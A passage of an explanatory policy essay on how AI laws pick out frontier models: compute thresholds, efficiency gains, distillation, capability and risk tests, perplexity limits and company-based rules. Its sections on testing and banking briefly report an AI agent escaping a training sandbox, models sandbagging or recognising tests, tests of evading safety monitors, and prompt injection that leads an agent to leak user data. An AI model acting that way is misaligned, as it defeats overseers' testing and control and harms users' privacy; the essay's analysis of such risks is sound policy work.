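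In their scheme, a developer that crosses the line has to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards it needs depend on the test results. For example, Epoch AI thinks Google's video generator Veo 3 probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but a video generator is of little obvious use for breaking into computers. If a law based on compute covered both Veo 3 and a language model that could write working exploits, both developers would have to run tests, but only the language model's developer would have to restrict who could use its model for hacking.

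Heim and Koessler make an exception for a few precautions needed before test results are available. A developer may need to guard a model against theft while training it, since security that begins after the tests could come too late. They would let the developer drop such measures if the tests showed them to be unnecessary.

They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, including the use-based rules on hiring and lending. Models of any size can cause copyright and privacy problems, and liability for an injury should not depend on how much compute was used to train the software.

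When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether a law should use the cost and number of computations at all, or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Transformer's article replies that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of evaluations, nearly all of them on models that could not plausibly be dangerous. Start-ups would struggle most with the cost. This is a good answer, because even a regulator that cares only about actual risk has to choose which models to examine first.

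Current law mostly uses the threshold as a filter. Heim and Koessler found that the duties above the line in both the executive order and the AI Act were mainly to notify, test, assess and secure. The FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, however much compute went into training it. The filter is of little use once a model is in service, though. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts that compute thresholds are useful for picking out models at the training stage, but points out that they do not govern what happens afterwards, when a developer can get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer on each question.

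This kind of filter also handles harmless models above the line much better than dangerous models below it. The developer of a harmless model pays for some unnecessary tests, but the law may not require anyone to test the dangerous one. The European Commission could still designate such a model if it learned of the danger, while California, New York and Illinois would have to change their definitions first.

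## Why can equally capable models fall on different sides of a compute threshold?

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, did nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and o1's, speculatively, at 4 × 10²⁵. If those numbers are roughly right, o1 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and R1 is below it, even though the two models have similar abilities. Training compute is only one of the things that make a model capable, and the others have become more important since lawmakers chose their thresholds.

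### Getting the same ability from less compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves with better model designs, training methods and data. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. Both were trained with about the same amount of compute, but the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

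The same February 2026 article estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

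If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀ r years. When r is 3, log₁₀ r is 0.477, so an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ about 2.1 years later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 2.7-fold | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.3 years |
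| 3-fold | Worked example | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |

Suppose a model only just crossed the American compute threshold in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. On these figures, another developer could match its capability using less compute than the EU's threshold at some point between August 2026 and spring 2029.

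The range is wide because the data are poor. A common method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measure how quickly that minimum fell. Few models have both a known compute figure and comparable test scores, so a handful can determine the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, and calls the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, used a similar method and estimated about sixtyfold. That is the rate for developers catching up with an ability someone else has already reached. Catching up is the relevant case for a legal threshold, because the law could miss a later model that is as dangerous as an earlier one but took much less compute to train.

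Small training runs may also benefit less from better algorithms than large ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to a few changes, above all the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements work the same way, they help developers with a lot of compute more than those trying to catch up with little. But these experiments were very small, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI thinks that better data also explains much of the progress.

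At any given time, some developers also need more compute than others to reach the same ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61-fold. If the least efficient developer needed 10²⁶ operations, the most efficient would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by drawing on a model that someone else has already trained. In *distillation*, a large "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The answers contain worked reasoning that is hard to find in ordinary text, so the student needs fewer examples. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, was an early case. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

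DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The table shows the scores that Epoch AI reports on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
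| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student scores nearly as high as the teacher on MATH but 12 points lower on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The smallest student scores less than half as high as the teacher on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill. This difference matters for the law because someone who wants to break into computers does not need a model with broad abilities.

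The distillation step takes very little compute. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough, according to Epoch AI. By the standard formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The student's earlier training took far more compute.

New York's legislature tried to address this with a rule on distilled models, which it later dropped. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model if the new model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" and its compute cost more than $5 million.

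The rule might have missed many distilled models anyway, because it counted only the cost of the "final training run". If a court took that to mean the distillation step, the counted cost of the 32-billion-parameter student would have been less than $1,000 at 2024 prices. The rule would have worked better for the smaller versions that frontier companies train at great expense and sell alongside their main models.

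### More training after the main run

In *reinforcement learning*, which comes after pre-training, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software. A computer scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that, by mid-2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total. By the end of that year, the cost of the later stages was approaching that of pre-training.

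The growth was so fast because the later stages started small and were unusually productive. When they made up 1% of the total, a developer could triple them by adding 2% to the total, and Epoch AI estimates that this helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. In its hypothetical example, based on GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model from early 2025, pre-training costs $200 million and later training $2 million. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training would produce a model about as good for roughly a ninth of the price. The tenfold saving in pre-training is rough and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

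Both the EU and the state laws require developers to include reinforcement learning in the compute total. But every operation counts equally toward that total, even when some add much more to a model's ability than others.

### Letting a model think for longer

OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, showed that a model could also improve without any change to its parameters. o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It can use the extra tokens to work out intermediate steps, find mistakes or try other approaches. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 100 times as much inference compute as one that writes 100.

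Another method is to run a model many times and keep the best result. Suppose a small model writes a working program in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a computer can test each program, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Used this way, the small model is nearly as reliable as a much larger one that succeeds 92% of the time on its first attempt. The method works well for software, where a test can show which attempt succeeded, but badly for questions whose answers are hard to check.

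OpenAI released o1 alongside a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

By 2026 the best models routinely reasoned at length. Fable 5.2, for example, spent 30 hours on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reasoning is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, so a user with a fixed budget can let a model reason for longer each year. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a much smaller effect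 could move a model across a threshold.

None of the thresholds counts inference compute. New York's original act came closest to addressing it, because it required developers to describe how they would test whether running a model with more computing power could increase the risk. The amended act has no such requirement.

### What counts as training compute?

Even if compute predicted ability perfectly, lawmakers would still have to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several hard cases:

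- A developer uses one model to write training data for another. This *synthetic data* takes compute to produce.
- A training run crashes, and the developer restarts it from an earlier saved copy.
- A developer tries a new training technique and it fails.
- A model goes on learning after its release.
- One model discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design for a second model that needs much less compute.

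California counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward a model's compute total, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate (2026) used the same wording in its bill to amend the RAISE Act.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more detailed. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

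| Compute used for | Does SB 53 count it? | Do the EU guidelines count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that stays private | Doesn't say | Yes, including data the developer threw away |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Doesn't say | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Doesn't say | No |
| Experiments that fail or only teach researchers something | Doesn't say | No |
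| Work lost when a run crashes | Doesn't say | Doesn't say, but probably no under the general rule |
| Learning after release | Probably, as a "subsequent" modification | Unclear, since the act's recital refers to methods used "prior to deployment" |
| Finding a new design with another model | Doesn't say | Unclear |

These choices can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 1 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data. The EU's method counts all three, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. If a California court decided that synthetic data did not count, the total under SB 53 would be 9 × 10²⁵, and the law would not apply.

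The exception for experiments leaves out a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or for answering users. The exception is sensible, because without it a company might have to count years of research towards one model. But it covers compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". If an AI system ran the experiments, found a better design and passed it straight to the next training run, it is unclear whether the exception would apply, because no human would have learnt anything. This question will come up more often as AI takes over more of the research at leading laboratories.

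### The incentive to stay below the line

Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many people and businesses have responded to that rule by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist expect AI developers to look for similarly creative ways to count compute if crossing a compute threshold brings strict duties.

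Today's thresholds mostly trigger reporting, testing and security duties, so a large company has little reason to hold back a model to avoid them. A licence requirement would give it a much stronger reason. Regulators would struggle to prove that a company had avoided a threshold on purpose, because the methods that reduce training compute also save money. DeepSeek, for example, had a good reason to train R1 cheaply with or without an EU threshold.

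Regulators mostly have to rely on developers' own figures. The European Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so a provider could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith when the true number was 1.1 × 10²⁵. Providers must document their assumptions, and the Commission can demand information from them, so it can check the arithmetic from documents.

Independent technical checks are less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates several by how ready they are:

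- Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use now, but they do not add up what a customer rents from different companies.
- Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to disguise the work.
- Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, but cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.
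- Meters built into chips could count operations directly. They would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become common enough to be useful.

Even a perfect meter would count operations without showing what they were for, so an inspector would still need the developer's records to distinguish operations used to generate private synthetic data, which count in the EU, from those used in a failed experiment, which do not. Under California's SB 53, officials must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered when they review the law's definitions. The first review is due by 1 January 2027.

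### Does compute still work as a filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because a first filter only has to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear. If the largest training runs usually produce them first, it matters less that smaller models catch up later, because by then regulators and developers should know what to look for.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that progress at the frontier came mainly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in algorithms added a factor of 7.5. It also found that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. So efficiency gains have done more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to produce new ones.

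The order in which countries reach new abilities also suggests that more compute gives developers a lead, though one of months rather than years. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones at four months since January 2026.

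In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether compute sets a stable limit on ability. They used about 7,000 versions of language models to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether limits based on older models held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks the limits held, with an error below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Hacking may behave more like mathematics, since Mythos Preview's skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, compute is least reliable as a guide to one of the abilities that most worry governments.

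The largest model is not always the best. An analyst told Transformer that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Three times GPT-4's estimated total is about 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold, so a filter set there would have missed most of the leading models of that period when they were new.

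This is a serious problem for the American threshold, but less so for the idea of using compute as a filter. The EU's lower threshold would probably have caught most of those models. The American threshold may also work better now than it did in 2025, because developers were expected to return to larger training runs. However, they no longer publish the figures that would show whether they did.

A lower threshold catches more of the important models but also more harmless ones, and it would have to keep falling as training becomes more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if training efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. No compute threshold would help if developers could train very dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to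 monitor, which *The Closing Window* (2026) warns could eventually happen if such gains continue.

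## Can tests of what a model can do draw the line?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply only above that number, so they may miss some of the most capable models. A law could avoid this by defining frontier models by their measured abilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that such a definition should hold up better as training becomes more efficient. But lawmakers would have to choose which ability to measure, and regulators would need results they could defend in court.

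### Dangerous, advanced or unfamiliar

An *absolute* test checks whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order included such a test alongside its compute threshold. A model met the test if someone could easily modify it to have the dangerous ability, even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from using that ability. An absolute test covers every model with the ability, however small, cheap or old, and those models stay covered unless someone changes the test.

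A *relative* test measures how close a model is to the best models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the term to any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Both definitions usually draw the line at about the level the best models had reached a year earlier.

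The auditing definition and the Forum's definition can give different answers when a developer keeps its best model from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to everyone in June. If restricted models count as part of the state of the art, a slightly weaker model released by another company in May 2027 would be more than a year behind and fall outside the auditing definition. But it could still be frontier AI by the Forum's definition, because the June model would not yet have been available to everyone for 12 months. The Forum's definition covers more models the longer companies keep their best ones private.

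Under either definition, GPT-6 Astra will no longer be covered by November 2027, when its better successor will have been on sale for a year. A relative test of general ability also leaves out narrow models, such as those trained on biological data, however dangerous they are. And because some model is always the best, the test would keep covering models even if they all proved harmless.

Under a test of *familiarity*, a model would be frontier AI until regulators knew enough about its abilities and risks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* takes the idea from the Toxic Substances Control Act, an American law that bans anyone from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is new.

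The table shows how the tests would treat four models, using hacking as the dangerous ability.

| Model | Absolute test | Relative test | Familiarity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in December 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered until regulators have studied it |
| GPT-6 Astra in December 2027 | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A small model from 2028 that hacks as well as Mythos Preview | Covered | Not covered | Covered at first |
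| The best general model of 2028, if it is bad at hacking | Not covered | Covered | Covered at first |

A familiarity test, like the relative test, suits rules that gather information better than rules that keep a dangerous ability from criminals, because the duties end once the regulator has learned what it needed. Some chemicals on the American list are also dangerous, and other rules have to deal with them.

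Models are also harder to list than chemicals. A chemical is the same substance whoever makes it, but developers keep adjusting a model after release and customers connect it to new software. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that these changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. A regulator with a list of familiar models would have to decide how much a model could change before it counted as new.

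### Limits on risk itself

Legislators could also write the limit in terms of risk. A *risk threshold* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a law might allow no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model contributes to an incident that kills 1,000 people. Risk is closer to what lawmakers care about than compute or ability is, and a risk threshold could exempt a very capable model that was demonstrably safe.

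The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points to aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have records of past flights and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has a short history, it may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and the harm it causes depends on how people and institutions respond.

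If an event has not happened in *n* years of operation, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/*n* a year. To show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without an incident. With 100 frontier models in service at any time, that would take three centuries. Any estimate today therefore rests mostly on expert judgement, which a company could easily dispute in court. People would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which depends on their values and can't be settled by testing.

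The Forum also describes a compromise called an *outcome threshold*, and cites Meta's safety policy as its example. A developer lists outcomes it would never accept, writes scenarios of how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The word "uniquely" could make the test easier to pass with each release, because once one public model can do something dangerous, a later model with the same ability is no longer unique.

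### Tests as a legal trigger

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that a definition based on ability can work for rules on release but is hard to use for rules on development, because test results usually come only after training. Yet some problems start before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). A law could require tests on unfinished versions of a model, but it would first need another way to identify which training runs to cover.

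Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who tried once would have a 70% chance of wrongly concluding that the model could not do it. Three attempts would reduce that chance to 34%, and ten to 3%. Better instructions, more tools or more computing time can also raise the success rate. A statute based on whether a model "can" carry out such an attack would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and real attackers would not keep to those limits.

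Lawmakers would also have to decide how reliable a model must be. Suppose a model answers 95% of a test's questions correctly on a single try, but only 80% correctly every time when each question is repeated and reworded. The lower figure matters more for a system that reads medical scans, while the higher one matters more for a hacking test, because an attacker who can try again needs to succeed only once.

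A score can mislead in other ways. If most of the questions a model gets wrong involve reading diagrams, a low score reflects how well it handles images more than its general ability. When the best models score within a point or two of one another, the test is little use for ranking them, as a relative definition requires.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of coding ability, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which can raise scores. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. If a statute had named this benchmark, regulators would have to keep using it until the legislature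 changed the law.

A statute can avoid that problem by describing the ability in general terms. The EU does this when it designates models by their capabilities, and an early draft of California's SB 1047 did it with a clause on "similar" performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests putting general wording in the statute and precise tests in the regulations under it, which an agency can update more easily. But until the agency writes those tests, developers cannot be sure whether the law applies to them.

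Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Some have said they suspected this during alignment evaluations, which examine how a model behaves. In capability evaluations, which examine what a model can do, the corresponding worry is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model that suspects a test is not necessarily sandbagging, but its suspicion makes a reassuring result less convincing, because testers cannot easily find out what it would have done otherwise.

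Finally, a rule that applies only to models with alarming test results gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One spends three months on testing, discovers that its model can write exploits, and takes on legal duties as a result. The other runs a few standard benchmarks, finds nothing alarming, and releases its model. The first company is worse off for having tested carefully, and the regulator doesn't learn what the second company's model can do.

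The best remedy is to make testing compulsory for developers that the law identifies in some other way, such as by compute or spending. Outsiders can also do some of the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking those the company prefers. It describes four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches only the first, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

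### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text and needs no list of tasks. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes perplexity as the model's "surprise" at the real data.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a sentence. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that root, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 here, is the loss that scaling laws describe.

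Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using this measure across the industry. He contends that most AI techniques only make use of an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so better prediction is the main thing to track. He also published OpenAI's own measurements, which the company had kept from competitors. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of them as logarithms, and the last column of the table converts them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

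| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate, but takes about five months at the new one. However, the test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from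 how OpenAI took the measurements.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he says he expects new models to become more aware of tests and the main methods of checking their behaviour to get worse.

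OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The proposal is about slowing development, but lawmakers could also use perplexity to decide which models a law covers. This would solve one problem with compute thresholds, because developers could not escape a perplexity limit by finding a more efficient way to train. Developers can also measure perplexity after pre-training, before they have a finished model for other tests.

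Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's curve, but pointed out that pre-training loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used. They compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

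| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pre-training figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. A compute threshold that includes reinforcement learning would at least have counted some of that later training.

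Kaplan was also concerned about incentives. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a cap on pre-training would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share the concern about better methods. If laboratories keep making discoveries they are not allowed to use, someone could steal those discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. The three still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and other companies could improve on it.

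Perplexity also has technical weaknesses. It rewards confidence as well as accuracy, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* discusses. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right. The second gives the right answer 99% nine times and 10% once, so it gets nine right. The second model has the lower (better) perplexity despite its mistake, 1.27 against 1.67.

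Companies' models are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. They predicted it equally well, but the one that divides it into six tokens has a perplexity of 4, while the one that divides it into eight has a perplexity of about 2.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for. Larsen and colleagues agree that an independent body could create a shared set of test data.

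Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to real text containing that letter. That trick would be easy to notice, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

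According to Faisal, Kaplan himself prefers to combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would check the results. These measures cover more of what matters than perplexity does, but they bring back the problems of effort, worn-out benchmarks and models that recognise when they are being tested.

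Perplexity may still have a modest legal use. Kaplan argues that loss tends to show the minimum a model can do, not the maximum. If he is right, lawmakers would have good reason to cover a model with low perplexity, but little reason to exempt one because its perplexity is high.

### Why companies use these tests for safeguards

Companies already use absolute tests in their safety frameworks. The most common kind is the capability threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A company names in advance an ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly and contagious pathogen, and then tests its models for it. A model that reaches the threshold needs closer examination and may need stronger safeguards before release.

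The weaknesses of testing matter less when a company is choosing its own safeguards. If it cannot tell whether its model has an ability, it can add the safeguards anyway, and a mistake may only block some harmless questions. But a law must either cover a model or not, and fines may depend on which. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that when a definition is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution and others break it by accident.

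Test results can also show which safeguards a model needs. A model skilled at hacking might need identity checks on security professionals, while one that knows about pathogens might need filters on biology questions. A legal definition that only sorts models into "frontier" and "other" can't show which of these safeguards to use. And a company can replace a benchmark that is no longer useful as soon as it finds a better one.

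A developer covered by California's law could set its own threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years, and doing so would probably break no rule.

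## Can a developer's size or spending draw the line?

A law that covered companies instead of models would still apply to Anthropic if its next model took half as much compute to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this kind of *entity-based* regulation in July 2025. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. A bank's spending on fraud detection would not count, because the definition includes only research on advanced models that are trained on large and varied data and that developers hope will match or beat a typical person at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

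The $1 billion is only an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the test with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what covered companies would have to do. The possibilities range from disclosure to a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or even the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. (Ball now works for OpenAI, which such a rule would cover, according to the list of contributors to *Trust but Verify*.)

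### Why regulate the company?

One reason is that companies change more slowly than models. In 2024 many people expected OpenAI's next frontier model to be a much larger version of GPT-4. Instead OpenAI changed its method and released o1, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from thinking for longer. Legislators without technical training can also follow which companies lead the field more easily than how those companies train models.

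Ball and Ramakrishnan compare bank regulation with drug regulation. American regulators approve drugs one at a time but supervise banks as institutions, with stricter rules for some sizes of bank than for others. Once a drug company has shipped a batch of pills, nothing it does will normally make those pills more dangerous. But a bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year.

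They think frontier AI is more like banking. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one system, and its developer has to keep defending it against new attacks. One such attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page reveals its user's private information. A model that passed every test on release could become unsafe a month later because someone invented a new attack. The comparison with banking works well for models that developers run on their own computers, but less well for open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it has about as much control over them as a drug company has over pills it has already sold.

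Some risks also depend on how a company behaves, and rules about individual models could miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

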